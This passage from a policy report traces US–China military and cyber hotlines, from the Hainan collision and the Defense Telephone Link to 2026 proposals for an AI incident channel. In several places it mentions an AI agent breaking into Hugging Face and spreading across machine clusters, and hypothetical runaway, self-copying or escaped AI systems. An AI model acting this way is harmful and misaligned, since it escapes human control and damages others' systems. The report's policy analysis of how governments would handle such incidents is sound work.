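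Jiang left for Latin America on April 4, putting Hu Jintao in charge. Tang counts eleven rounds of talks between Prueher and Zhou from April 5 to 10, and six drafts of an American letter. The first draft expressed only "concern" about the pilot. The second offered regret but refused an apology. The fourth asked for the plane back by May 7, a condition Beijing rejected. The fifth dropped that deadline, used the words "very sorry" and largely satisfied the Chinese side. Darryl Johnson remembered that the process virtually stopped until Jiang came home around April 9. That conflicts with Tang's dates and with Jiang's schedule, which had him away until April 17, after the crew's release.

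In Chile, Jiang remarked that people who bump into each other in the street normally say "excuse me". Wilder's office told Bush that Jiang was signaling he could accept something short of a formal apology.

Prueher delivered the letter on the afternoon of April 11. In it, the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and "very sorry" that the EP-3 had entered Chinese airspace without verbal clearance, but it accepted no blame for the collision. Tang took the letter as an apology, though the Americans maintained that it wasn't one. The crew flew out the next morning after 11 days on the island, and the plane was returned in pieces that summer.

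Silence explains the ten to twelve hours before the first meeting and part of the wait to see the crew. For most of the remaining time, the two governments were talking, often several times a day, but disagreed about responsibility. Disbelief only partly describes this disagreement. Tang told Prueher that it was an error to treat the collision as "a purely technical matter", so better evidence about the flight paths would probably not have ended the dispute. A faster line might have got Sealock to the crew sooner and let the presidents speak before they took public positions. It would probably not have brought the crew home much earlier, because the agreement depended on a few words in two languages, and the negotiators needed written drafts to work them out.

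The most dangerous moment came before any diplomat knew of the accident. Osborn told The Wire China that the second Chinese fighter moved in behind his crippled plane, and that its pilot asked for permission to shoot the plane down but was refused by his controllers. The EP-3's crew called on the international emergency frequency, but nobody at the airfield replied. The plane landed 26 minutes after the collision, too soon for a call between Washington and Beijing to have made a difference.

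## The Defense Telephone Link and the balloon of 2023

When the two planes collided off Hainan in 2001, the Pentagon had no direct line to the Chinese Ministry of National Defense, and getting one took years. President George W. Bush raised the idea with President Hu Jintao in September 2007, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates discussed it in China that November, according to Arms Control Today's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*. War on the Rocks notes that Beijing refused to let US Navy ships into Hong Kong ahead of a storm that same month. The talks continued anyway, and on February 29, 2008, David Sedney of the Pentagon and Major General Qian Lihua of the Chinese ministry signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the Defense Telephone Link. A Pentagon spokesman said it would help the two militaries "make contact quickly, clarify issues and avoid miscalculations", according to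 Defense News' *China, U.S. To Create Hot Line* (2009).

Gates tried the link that April. *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (Baker, 2008) reports that he talked briefly with the Chinese defense minister, General Liang Guanglie, and congratulated him on his recent promotion.

### How a call is arranged

To use the Defense Telephone Link, one defense ministry asks the other for a call or videoconference between senior officials. If the other agrees, the officials talk over encrypted lines, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). In 2015 the two ministries agreed on detailed rules for using the link in a crisis, which they attached to an earlier memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities. The USC US-China Institute has published the text.

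Under these rules, the side that wants a call sends a written request. The request names the official on each side who would talk, gives a reason, proposes a time and an alternative, and specifies voice, video or an ordinary unsecured phone line. The rules require only an "appropriate level" rather than particular posts, so a minister, a chief of staff or a regional commander could use the link. If the person requested is unavailable, either side may propose a substitute or someone of lower rank.

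The side that wants to talk should normally give 48 hours' notice, but in a crisis it may request a call without notice. The 48-hour requirement that Karson and Koh describe therefore applies only to ordinary calls. The other side should reply within 24 hours, and both should try to complete an agreed call within 48 hours of the request. Even if both ministries follow these rules in a crisis, the caller could wait a day to learn whether the other side will talk. By comparison, the AI agent that broke into Hugging Face spread through several clusters of machines in a weekend.

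The rules describe the arrangement as voluntary and use "should" throughout, so neither ministry is obliged to take a call. A ministry could refuse every request and still follow the rules, as long as it replied promptly and in writing. The US–Soviet agreement of 1971 was much stricter, since it required each government to report certain nuclear accidents immediately. The Chinese and American ministries did promise to review all proposed calls once a year, including those that never took place, at an existing meeting called the Defense Policy Coordination Talks.

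### Ringing in an empty room

Sedney, who had negotiated the agreement, told Fortune that the Chinese were "very reluctant to use it in any substantive purpose". They answered American test calls and thanked the Americans for calling with good wishes on a Chinese holiday. When the subject was more sensitive, the staff promised to check with their leaders and call back, but nothing happened.

At least once, nobody picked up. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded a US surveillance ship in the South China Sea and demanded that it leave. Kristen Gunness, then advising the US Navy's top officer, recalled: "No one answered. It just rang." Officials from the two militaries did not talk until about 24 hours later.

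The best-known description of the problem came from Kurt Campbell, President Joe Biden's chief adviser on Asia, in May 2021. He said that the couple of times the Americans had used the hotline, it had "just rung in an empty room for hours upon hours". The South China Morning Post's *China watches for changes to US’ Taiwan policy after Kurt Campbell’s comments* reported that he did not elaborate, so it is unclear which line he meant or when it rang. He may have meant the 2009 incident, which fits his description best. A later commentary from the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, made the remark more general, reporting that Campbell had said hotlines tend to "ring endlessly in empty rooms".

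Campbell's remark is therefore weak evidence of how often calls have gone unanswered. It also suggests a different problem from the one Sedney had. A government can fix an empty room by assigning a duty officer to it, but Sedney usually did reach a duty officer, who had no authority to discuss anything that mattered. An AI channel staffed around the clock could have the same lack of authority.

### The working group and Milley's calls

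In August 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper and the Chinese defense minister, General Wei Fenghe, agreed to develop "the systems necessary for crisis communications and risk reduction", according to the Pentagon. Their officials held the first meeting of a Crisis Communications Working Group by video on October 28 and 29. They discussed the concepts of crisis communication, prevention and management, according to the American announcement quoted in ANI (2020). South China Morning Post's *China-US tension* reported that the two sides agreed they needed ways to communicate promptly during a crisis and to assess it together afterwards.

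That week, the Chinese military was more worried about unfounded rumors that the Trump administration was planning to attack Chinese-claimed islands in the South China Sea. The United States denied a report of a possible drone attack, according to Reuters' *Chinese, U.S. military chiefs hold crisis communication, says China defence ministry* (2020).

General Milley made his reassuring call to General Li Zuocheng on October 30, the day after the working group finished. Milley later told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Esper had directed him to tell the Chinese that President Donald Trump did not intend to attack. Milley and Li spoke again on January 8, 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol. According to Milley's testimony, the Chinese had requested the second call on December 31, before the riot.

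The request matters because it was the PLA that sought the call. In October its commanders feared an attack and wanted to hear what Milley had to say. After the Belgrade bombing and the Hainan collision, both of which killed Chinese citizens, Chinese leaders were angry, and it was the Americans who wanted to talk. After an AI accident, Chinese officials might urgently want a call if they suspected that an American system was about to do more damage, but they might not if the damage was done and they blamed Washington for it.

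The good contacts of late 2020 didn't last. According to the Pacific Forum, the PLA soon refused to attend an annual meeting on safety at sea. Esper later wrote that he could reach Wei quickly to clear up misunderstandings. But Lloyd Austin, who became defense secretary in January 2021, did not speak to Wei until April 20, 2022, according to WSLS's *US Pentagon chief speaks for 1st time to Chinese counterpart* (2022).

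Part of the delay came from a dispute about rank. AFP's *Bad connections* (2021) cites a report that the Chinese had rebuffed Austin three times. The Global Times, a newspaper close to the Chinese government, answered that China was open to talks but Austin had asked for Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. The commission is the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces, and a Chinese defense minister has much less power than an American one. The Americans wanted someone with authority over the PLA, but the Chinese offered their defense minister because his title matched Austin's. The 2015 rules let either side suggest a substitute but don't specify which officials are counterparts. An AI channel would need to specify this in advance, particularly because the two governments divide responsibility for AI differently.

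### August 2022: Beijing cancels the talks

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. Beijing regards the island as Chinese territory, and the PLA responded with large exercises around it. On August 5, China's foreign ministry listed eight countermeasures in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). China canceled three military contacts: talks between theater commanders, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the MMCA meetings on maritime safety. It also suspended cooperation on illegal immigration, criminal cases, transnational crime, drugs and climate change.

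The first item probably meant a phone call. The official English text has "Theater Commanders Talk", but the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *ITOW* (2022) translates the Chinese as "the phone call between the leaders" of the two sides' military theaters. A theater commander runs all of a country's forces in one region, so these officers would be the first to deal with a clash near Taiwan.

The Defense Telephone Link does not appear on the list, but cancelling the Defense Policy Coordination Talks removed the meeting at which the two sides were supposed to review each year's calls. Republic World's *China's army officials 'ghosting' calls from Pentagon amid tensions over Taiwan* (2022) summarizes a Politico report that senior Chinese officers also failed to return multiple calls that week from their American counterparts, including Austin and Milley. Politico relied on three unnamed people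 familiar with the attempts. Their account is consistent with what Beijing was doing openly, but the evidence is weaker than for the 2023 refusal, which both governments confirmed.

Hot Air's *Pentagon chiefs’ calls to China go unanswered amid Taiwan crisis* (2022) quotes Randall Schriver, the Pentagon's top official for Asia under Trump, who argued that the two militaries needed these contacts even more when their forces were operating close together. Senior Colonel Wu Qian, the Chinese defense ministry's spokesman, defended the cancellations as a "necessary warning" and called them "fully reasonable, appropriate and moderate" (Jiang, 2022, *China's Defense Ministry defends cancellation of military talks*). He added that "communication needs sincerity" and accused the United States of creating crises in the name of managing them.

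By November relations had improved. Austin met Wei in Cambodia, and after Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Indonesia, the two governments announced they would resume several of the dialogues Beijing had shut down.

### The balloon

Less than three months later, a large Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. The US government said it was there to spy, while China said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course. On February 3, 2023, China offered what CNN (2023) called a rare expression of "regret". A senior State Department official acknowledged the statement but said the balloon had violated American sovereignty. That morning, Secretary of State Antony Blinken told China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, by phone that he was postponing a trip to Beijing.

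On February 4, an American fighter shot the balloon down. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Austin and Wei, and China declined. The Pentagon disclosed the refusal three days later. Its spokesman, Brigadier General Pat Ryder, said the United States believed in keeping lines open "in order to responsibly manage the relationship".

On February 9, the Chinese defense ministry explained why it had rejected the US proposal for a phone call. *China rejects US' phone call proposal* (Jiang, 2023) quotes the ministry's spokesman, Senior Colonel Tan Kefei, who said that the United States had insisted on using force against a civilian airship, which "seriously violated international norms and set a bad precedent". He said China did not accept the proposal because Washington, through this "irresponsible and seriously wrong move", had "failed to establish the required atmosphere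 for dialogue and exchanges between the two militaries". Tan also said that China reserved the right to use necessary means in similar situations.

Tan's statement shows that the ministry had received the request and knew that Austin wanted to talk about the balloon. Tan treated a call as something the Americans had to earn by behaving properly, and he did not say that Wei was busy or that Austin had asked for the wrong person. On that view, a hotline is least available just after an act that Beijing considers hostile, which is when Washington most wants to use it.

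The refusal itself probably did little harm, because the balloon had already been shot down, it carried no crew, and Blinken and Wang had been in contact the day before. Ely Ratner, the Pentagon's top official for Asia, worried about the precedent. He told a Senate committee that the difficulty of reaching the Chinese military in a crisis was "really dangerous". Lyle Morris, who had worked on China at the Pentagon, feared another collision like the one off Hainan, in a more hostile political climate.

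The episode also reversed the roles of 1999, with the Chinese saying that an accident had happened and the Americans not accepting it as an excuse. Beijing had offered its explanation and regret without using the military line, and both had reached Washington before the balloon was shot down. Blinken still called the flight a violation of international law, and Biden ordered the shootdown anyway. If a Chinese AI system broke into American networks and Beijing called it a malfunction, US officials might be just as skeptical.

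Beijing kept the military contacts closed for months. In March 2023 Admiral John Aquilino, who led US Indo-Pacific Command, said two Chinese commanders were refusing to talk to him (The Washington Times, 2023). US sanctions on Li Shangfu, Wei's successor as defense minister, were another obstacle. The Pentagon maintained that the sanctions did not prevent him from meeting Austin, according to George Washington University's account.

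### Contacts since November 2023

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to resume phone calls between theater commanders, as U.S. Indo-Pacific Command later noted. Other contacts resumed first. In January 2024 a Chinese major general visited the Pentagon for the first such defense talks since 2021 (Kendrick, *US and China try a little jaw-jaw to avoid war-war over Taiwan*). On April 16 Austin spoke by video with Admiral Dong Jun, who had replaced Li (Pentagon, *Readout of Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III's Call*, 2024). When the two later met in person, Austin supported a plan for a crisis communications working group to meet by the end of the year.

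The commanders' call took ten months to arrange. In September 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, Aquilino's successor, spoke by video with General Wu Yanan, the head of the PLA's Southern Theater Command, which covers the South China Sea. It was a useful first contact between two officers who might have to manage an accident together, but it was not held in response to one.

Two months later, Dong declined to meet Austin at a gathering of defense ministers in Laos, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. A senior US defense official doubted that this was the real reason, telling reporters that Beijing had already used sanctions, the balloon and Pelosi's visit as grounds to stop talking (Military Times, 2024). The refusal came after a year of restored contacts and without any sudden crisis, so regular meetings had not guaranteed the next one.

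Talks resumed under the second Trump administration, including a maritime safety meeting in Shanghai in April 2025. That November, just after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he and Dong had agreed to set up military channels. AP's *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels* quotes him as saying that relations had "never been better". Hegseth said the channels were meant to "deconflict and deescalate any problems that arise", but such channels had existed for years, as The Standard's *US seeks to reboot military channels with China after Trump Xi meet* pointed out. An article in The Watch, a US military magazine, concluded the same month that the talks of the previous year or so had not produced a reliable crisis link between the two militaries.

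The warmer tone continued in 2026. At a security conference in Singapore in May, Hegseth spoke for about 30 minutes without mentioning Taiwan. He said that ties with Beijing were "better than they've been in many years" (Fortune, 2026). Around the beginning of September, Paparo met General Yang Zhibin of the Eastern Theater Command in Canada. *川普習近平會面前夕 美中兩大戰區司令部人員加拿大首度面晤* reports that it was their first meeting in person (程, 2026). Yang's command is responsible for operations around Taiwan, so he would be particularly important to reach in a crisis.

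The two sides scheduled all of these contacts ahead of time. Beijing has shown that it will talk when relations are good, but whether it would now take an emergency call like the one Austin requested in February 2023 remains untested.

### Where the link stands

In September 2026, shortly before Xi visited Washington, the two governments were discussing better military communication channels, according to The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026), which cited people familiar with the talks. On November 2 and 3, defense officials met in Washington for what is now called the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group. The Pentagon's principal director for China and a PLA senior colonel led the two sides. The officials discussed "additional channels" and ways to communicate quickly, according to the American account reported in Newsroom America's *U.S.,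 China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

The Chinese ministry confirmed that this was the group's fourth meeting and said that it had covered how to avoid "misunderstanding and miscalculation". Asked about reports that Hegseth and Paparo might soon visit China, its spokesman, Chen Xi, said only that the two defense establishments were coordinating on dialogues at different levels, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026).

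Neither government's account of the November meeting mentions the Defense Telephone Link. The additional channels could supplement or eventually replace it. Neither account describes a duty to answer, which the link has lacked since 2008.

The Americans also have to keep track of whom to call. *PLA Watch #27* (Morris, M'Ba and Ho, 2026) reports that the Chinese Communist Party's leadership formally approved the expulsion of 16 senior military officers in late October 2026. Personal relationships like those Paparo has built with his counterparts are of little use if those officers lose their posts before a crisis. A channel assigned to a continuously staffed office would survive such a purge better than one that depends on two commanders knowing each other, although a nervous newcomer in that office might be even less willing to speak without permission.

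## The maritime safety talks and the 2015 cyber hotline

The Defense Telephone Link connects senior officials, and Beijing has treated a call on it as a political favor. The maritime safety talks under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) and the 2015 cyber agreement instead left most of the contact to specialists with narrow technical jobs. The maritime talks have lasted almost 29 years, with long gaps. The hotline set up under the cyber agreement took more than a year to open and seems to have lapsed soon afterwards.

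### How the maritime talks work

Defense Secretary William Cohen and the Chinese defense minister, Chi Haotian, signed the MMCA in Beijing on January 19, 1998. *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (U.S. Department of State, 1998) provides for an annual meeting of two or three days, working groups of specialists, and special meetings on particular concerns. An admiral or general leads each delegation, which also includes civilians from the defense and foreign ministries and officers who work at sea. The suggested topics include search and rescue, avoiding accidents, and how ships should communicate when they meet. Both sides must agree on the agenda, so either can keep a subject off it. They keep the details private and publish at most an agreed summary.

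The MMCA does not require either side to report an accident, and a side that can't take part in a meeting only has to notify the other in writing. Kan (2014), in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, wrote that the agreement only arranged meetings, "to talk about talking".

The working group now meets twice a year, according to Reuters. The American delegates come from U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the Pacific headquarters of the navy and air force, and the Coast Guard. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) describes the sessions as "discussions between operators". For years the PLA sent mainly naval officers, although its fighter jets were also making unusually close passes. Its air force attended in April 2025, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2025).

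### Meetings held, missed and resumed

The table below lists the main known meetings and gaps. The 2001 entries come from Pedrozo's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012), and the 2006 to 2012 entries come from Kan. Later entries draw on The Diplomat's *US and China Conclude Annual Military Safety Talks in Hawaii* (2017), VOV World, Reuters, DVIDS's *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army*, Indo-Pacific Command's announcements and Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026).

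| Date | Meeting or gap |
| --- | --- |
| September and December 2001 | A special meeting in Guam and a working group in Beijing discuss the Hainan collision. |
| Fall 2006 | After eight years of talks, the two militaries hold their first exercise under the agreement, a search and rescue drill. |
| 2007 | No meetings take place. |
| February 2008 | The annual meeting resumes in Qingdao. |
| October 2010 | The delegations meet in Honolulu. |
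| 2011 | A working group meets in Qingdao, but there is no annual meeting. |
| September 2012 | The annual meeting resumes. |
| Fall 2017 | The delegations hold their annual talks in Honolulu. |
| December 2021 | The delegations meet for the last time before a long break. |
| August 2022 | Beijing cancels the talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. |
| After November 2023 | Talks resume in Honolulu, once Biden and Xi have agreed to restore military contacts. |
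| April 2025 | A working group meets in Shanghai, the first working-level military talks of Trump's second term. |
| November 2025 | The working group and the annual meeting take place in Honolulu. |
| May 2026 | The working group meets in Honolulu. |
| November 2026 | The working group and the annual meeting take place in Shanghai, and the two sides agree on an agenda for 2027. |

The talks have restarted after every break, but their technical subject did not stop Beijing from canceling them in 2022, along with the commanders' phone call.

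The US and Soviet navies kept up a similar arrangement much more steadily. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for close encounters and led to yearly reviews. According to a December 2023 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, these reviews continued even when the two countries had suspended all other military contacts. The one notable delay lasted six months, in 1985, after an American officer was killed in East Germany.

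In the article, a former adviser to the US delegation thinks the MMCA is weaker partly because only the two defense ministries signed it, whereas the 1972 agreement was between governments. The adviser would like the United States and China to have a government-level agreement too. That might help, but Jiang Zemin declined to use even the direct line between the two presidents after the Belgrade bombing.

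### Whether conduct at sea improved

Two years after the 1972 agreement took effect, incidents between the US and Soviet navies had fallen from 100 a year to 40, according to Pedrozo, a retired US Navy lawyer who worked at the Pentagon during the MMCA negotiations. The MMCA has had no comparable success. The Hainan collision happened three years after the MMCA was signed. In March 2009, two Chinese cargo ships tried to snag the sonar cable of the USNS Impeccable, then stopped in front of it and forced it to make an emergency halt. Gunness recalled the phone ringing unanswered during this incident.

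A US fleet commander said in 2011 that Chinese warships ignored radio calls from American ships in Asia, although they did talk to American ships by radio on anti-piracy patrols off Africa. The Chinese officers evidently knew how to communicate with the Americans, so more meetings about procedure would not have made them respond in Asia.

In November 2014 the two defense ministers signed rules of behavior for encounters at sea, and in 2015 they added rules for aircraft. Under the rules, crews should not, for example, simulate attacks by aiming guns or fire-control radars at the other side. The rules give officers something concrete to check at the annual MMCA meetings, and officers reviewed compliance at the meeting in Shanghai in November 2026, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The MMCA was only partly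 responsible for the rules, because Xi had proposed a separate working group on them to Obama in 2013.

The timing also makes it hard to credit the rules with safer conduct. The American commander in the Pacific already described encounters as increasingly professional in July 2013, more than a year before the signing. By 2023 the Americans again complained of dangerous flying, including a Chinese fighter's close approach to a B-52 bomber. Paparo believed that Chinese crews had "been directed to be more aggressive". If he was right, the crews were following orders rather than misunderstanding the rules.

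### A durable habit or a forum for complaints

At the talks in Honolulu in October 2010, the Americans raised several unsafe approaches by Chinese ships and aircraft. The Chinese officers complained about American reconnaissance. According to Kan, they rejected the possibility of an accident because, in their view, any collision would be the Americans' fault for being there.

This argument rests on a legal dispute that officers can't settle. China claims the right to restrict foreign military activity in its exclusive economic zone, which reaches 200 nautical miles from its coast, and the United States denies this. Pedrozo calls the two positions irreconcilable. He adds that civilian agencies' ships and aircraft carried out most of the harassment from 2005 to 2009, so an agreement between navies couldn't cover it. Randall Schriver, by then a former US official, also doubted that the PLA wanted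 safety rules as much as it wanted the reconnaissance to stop.

The complaints have continued. After the May 2026 meeting, the Chinese navy praised good communication but in the same statement condemned American "close-in reconnaissance and harassment", according to *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication* (Jiang, 2026). The American side also complained in April 2025, when it said the talks were about reducing unsafe actions by the PLA. In May 2026 it referred more neutrally to unsafe "encounters".

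Publicity of this kind makes it harder to admit a mistake. The Naval Institute's article describes a Soviet admiral who admitted at a private review that one of his pilots had broken the rules, and said the pilot would be punished. The article expresses doubt that a Chinese admiral would do the same after the Americans had publicized an incident.

Supporters of the talks value them mainly as regular contact. Colonel Ian Francis, who led the American delegation when the talks resumed, called them his command's "primary means" of discussing safety directly with the PLA. A Chinese military expert said in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) that such dialogue could reduce miscalculation. Godek and Elmgren, who propose adapting the MMCA's format for AI, conclude from such precedents that talks can last if they are regular and narrow and both sides see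 a practical use for them. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (*Before the first AI crisis*, 2026) likewise want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before they need to.

The record supports a modest version of this view. The habit has lasted for decades, but it has lapsed for months or years at a time. The two governments can skip a year of talks about definitions, but they can't wait for relations to recover before warning each other about a runaway AI agent. They could also repeat the argument of 2010 in an AI forum if American officials came to discuss accidents and Chinese officials came to demand an end to American cyber operations.

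### The Obama–Xi cyber agreement

China left a joint working group on cyber problems after the United States indicted five PLA members in 2014 for hacking, according to The Daily Signal's *Rebooting the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue*. Obama and Xi agreed on a replacement during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2015.

Under the terms the White House published, each government should respond in a timely way when the other asked for information or help over malicious cyber activity. Each also agreed to cooperate with requests to investigate cybercrimes, collect electronic evidence and curb harmful activity coming from its territory, as far as its laws allowed. Both agreed not to hack companies for trade secrets to give their own firms an advantage. The promise to respond was firmer than anything in the rules for the Defense Telephone Link, but it set no deadline.

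A ministerial dialogue, planned for twice a year, would review how quickly and how well each side had answered the other's requests. The US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security led the American side, with the FBI and the intelligence agencies taking part. For China, the agreement named the Ministry of Public Security (which runs the police), the Ministry of State Security (a civilian intelligence service), the Ministry of Justice and the state internet office. It named neither country's defense ministry, even though the hackers in the 2014 indictment belonged to the PLA. CyberScoop's *U.S. moves ahead on anti-cybercrime cooperation with Chinese* noted that the arrangement also left out national security espionage. In 2017, CFR's *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* reported that the US military still seemed to want more chances to discuss cyberspace with the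 PLA.

The hotline was meant more for escalating stalled requests than for raising an alarm. Lynch and Johnson described it in *Joint Statement by Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch* as a way to handle urgent issues that "have not otherwise been successfully resolved". Investigators would first make an ordinary request, and if it stalled, a senior official could call a counterpart. Beijing Review reported that the line would connect ministers and vice ministers.

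### Whether anyone used the cyber hotline

Officials from the two governments met in Washington on December 1, 2015. They agreed on guidelines for what a request should contain and how promptly to answer it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). They had not yet written the hotline's scope and procedures. In April 2016 they held a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imagined incident. That June they adopted a work plan for the hotline and decided to test it before September, according to the *Joint Summary of Outcomes* (2016).

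Progress was slow enough to attract ridicule. CFR's *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017) reports that by June the two sides had spent almost nine months setting up an email address to communicate. US officials were hinting that China was not serious about doing more than attending talks, according to Dark Reading's *US, China Agree To Set Up A Cyber Hotline*.

At their third meeting, in December 2016, both governments "welcomed the launch" of the hotline, more than 14 months after the presidents had agreed on it. They also decided to "continue to use" it and to review its use routinely, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016). The word "continue" suggests that someone had already used or at least tested the line, but the official summaries don't report any test results,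 the number of calls or any case that a call helped to resolve. The Chinese co-chair, Guo Shengkun, said the dialogue as a whole had brought tangible results, according to China's State Council.

The Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met on October 4, 2017. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* records that both sides intended to "maintain and make full use of" the hotline for significant cyber incidents. They hoped to meet again in 2018.

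This is the last known official reference to the hotline in use. Mitchell (2018) reported that in July 2018, as a trade war began, the State Department said only that it might "pursue opportunities for continued dialogue" about the 2015 commitments. Neither government is known to have formally closed the hotline. It most likely lapsed after October 2017, when the meetings meant to review it stopped.

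The much-mocked email address has a better record. In January 2017, Chinese participants in an unofficial meeting in Beijing said it had handled over 2,000 incidents, mainly networks of hijacked computers, counterfeit websites and website vulnerabilities. That is roughly ten a day since the previous June, so most were probably short technical notices. The figure comes only from the Chinese side and doesn't measure how many notices got a useful reply. Still, it far exceeds the cyber traffic between the American and Russian risk reduction centers.

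### Authorship, secrecy and private companies

A cyberattack, like an AI incident, often leaves its victim unsure who was behind it. The 2015 agreement partly avoided this problem because each government's promise covered harmful activity "emanating from their territory". An American official could ask Beijing to stop an attack from a server in China without accusing the Chinese government. This matters because Chinese officials have long answered accusations by saying that attribution is difficult or impossible. At the January 2017 meeting, Chinese participants were unconvinced even by the American evidence that Russia stole Democratic Party emails, though some were interested in a neutral body that could investigate such cases.

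An AI channel could copy this wording. If an unidentified agent broke into a Chinese network from a data center in Virginia, Beijing could ask Washington to have the machines shut off before determining whose agent it was. The request would be less useful if the agent was running in a third country or had copied itself to several countries.

Secrecy is a harder problem to solve. A government that asks for help reveals that someone has broken into its systems, and perhaps how it found out. The email address mostly handled problems that neither government was ashamed of and that criminals could have caused. Leaving out espionage made an agreement possible, but it also excluded the intrusions most likely to start a crisis. An AI channel that covered only fraud and other crime might work smoothly for years and still have no procedure for a stolen frontier model or an escaped military system.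 The MMCA's promise to keep discussions confidential would be worth copying if both governments then refrained from publicizing their complaints.

Private companies hold much of the evidence about cyberattacks, as they do about AI incidents. The officers at the maritime talks belong to the organizations that operate the ships and aircraft, so they can ask their own crews what happened. The cyber hotline connected ministers, who first had to get the facts from companies. In December 2016 the two governments planned a roundtable with technology companies for early 2017, but their October 2017 summary does not mention it.

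## Proposals for an AI incident channel, 2024 to 2026

Most proposals for an AI incident channel appeared around official talks. The United States and China held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and Ruhl published the case for an AI hotline a few weeks later. The two governments then went two years without another formal dialogue. Interest revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point in the effort to restart talks. By the time Trump visited Beijing in May, researchers in both countries were publishing proposals.

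*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) describes the official plan of September 2026 as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary, non-binding step that helps rivals communicate without limiting what either may build. Most of the private proposals also fit this description. They differ mainly in where to start. Some would create a new line, some would extend existing lines to cover AI, and others would begin with regular meetings.

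### An old line with a new subject

Ruhl, a senior researcher at the donor-advising charity Founders Pledge, wants a hotline that covers both civilian and military AI. It could be a dedicated line, but Ruhl would also accept "an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing hotlines". Ruhl assumes that prevention will sometimes fail. Even well-tested autonomous systems can behave unexpectedly, and militaries that compete to deploy them may test them less. Fighting may also speed up until commanders lose control of it, a prospect that Chinese experts call "battlefield singularity" and Western ones "hyperwar".

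Ruhl thinks the idea is politically feasible because it doesn't immediately raise sensitive subjects such as export controls on advanced chips. The evidence is that experts in both countries have supported similar measures. The US National Security Commission on AI suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, developed the idea in a study that Ruhl's own fund paid for. Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel, has also praised the 1972 agreement as a model for managing US–China competition. But such an agreement would govern encounters between military machines, so none of these endorsements shows support for a hotline about a civilian laboratory's model.

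Using the existing lines would save time and money, but they connect the wrong people for civilian incidents. If an American company lost control of a model, the warning would have to go through the White House or the Pentagon to a Chinese leader or defense official, who would then have to find someone who understood it.

The US also could not reliably meet Ruhl's suggested duty to give China notice of major training runs, because companies no longer have to report such runs to the US government. An executive order required them to do so in 2024, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order that replaced it in June 2026 only encourages developers of certain models to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

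### Four gaps in the present channels

Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) make the most detailed case for a new line in provisional recommendations published soon after the May 2026 summit. They argue that the presidential hotline, the Defense Telephone Link and ad hoc contacts between embassies fall short in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience.

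To save time, the proposals would have notifications go straight to technical staff without first passing up the political chain. On the Defense Telephone Link, by contrast, the other ministry has a day to reply even in a crisis.

Under the proposal, each country would pair its diplomats with a technical agency that supplies the expertise. The US State Department would lead on the American side because it already runs the country's nuclear risk reduction center. It would have support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. The two could set up an "AI Risk Reduction Center" with a director from State and a deputy from CAISI. China's Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that oversees security reviews of AI models before release.

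The two governments have no shared definitions or procedures for AI incidents. Karson and Koh propose a common list of incident types and a standard notification form, drawing on a reporting framework from the Organization for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a public database of AI incidents, and a Georgetown University framework for classifying AI harms. They also propose three tiers that determine when officials use the channel and how it works in each case.

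The proposal says the channel should be resilient, meaning that it should survive a political quarrel. Civilian agencies would run it, since Beijing tends to cut military contacts first, and both governments would formally recognize it and provide for its renewal. They would also exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep it active.

Routine use has the best historical support, because the centers in Washington and Moscow kept exchanging messages after the invasion of Ukraine. The case for civilian hosts is weaker. Beijing suspended civilian cooperation as well as military talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the 2015 cyber hotline, which was also civilian, seems to have lapsed within about a year of opening. Karson and Koh concede that no US–China channel is immune to political shocks.

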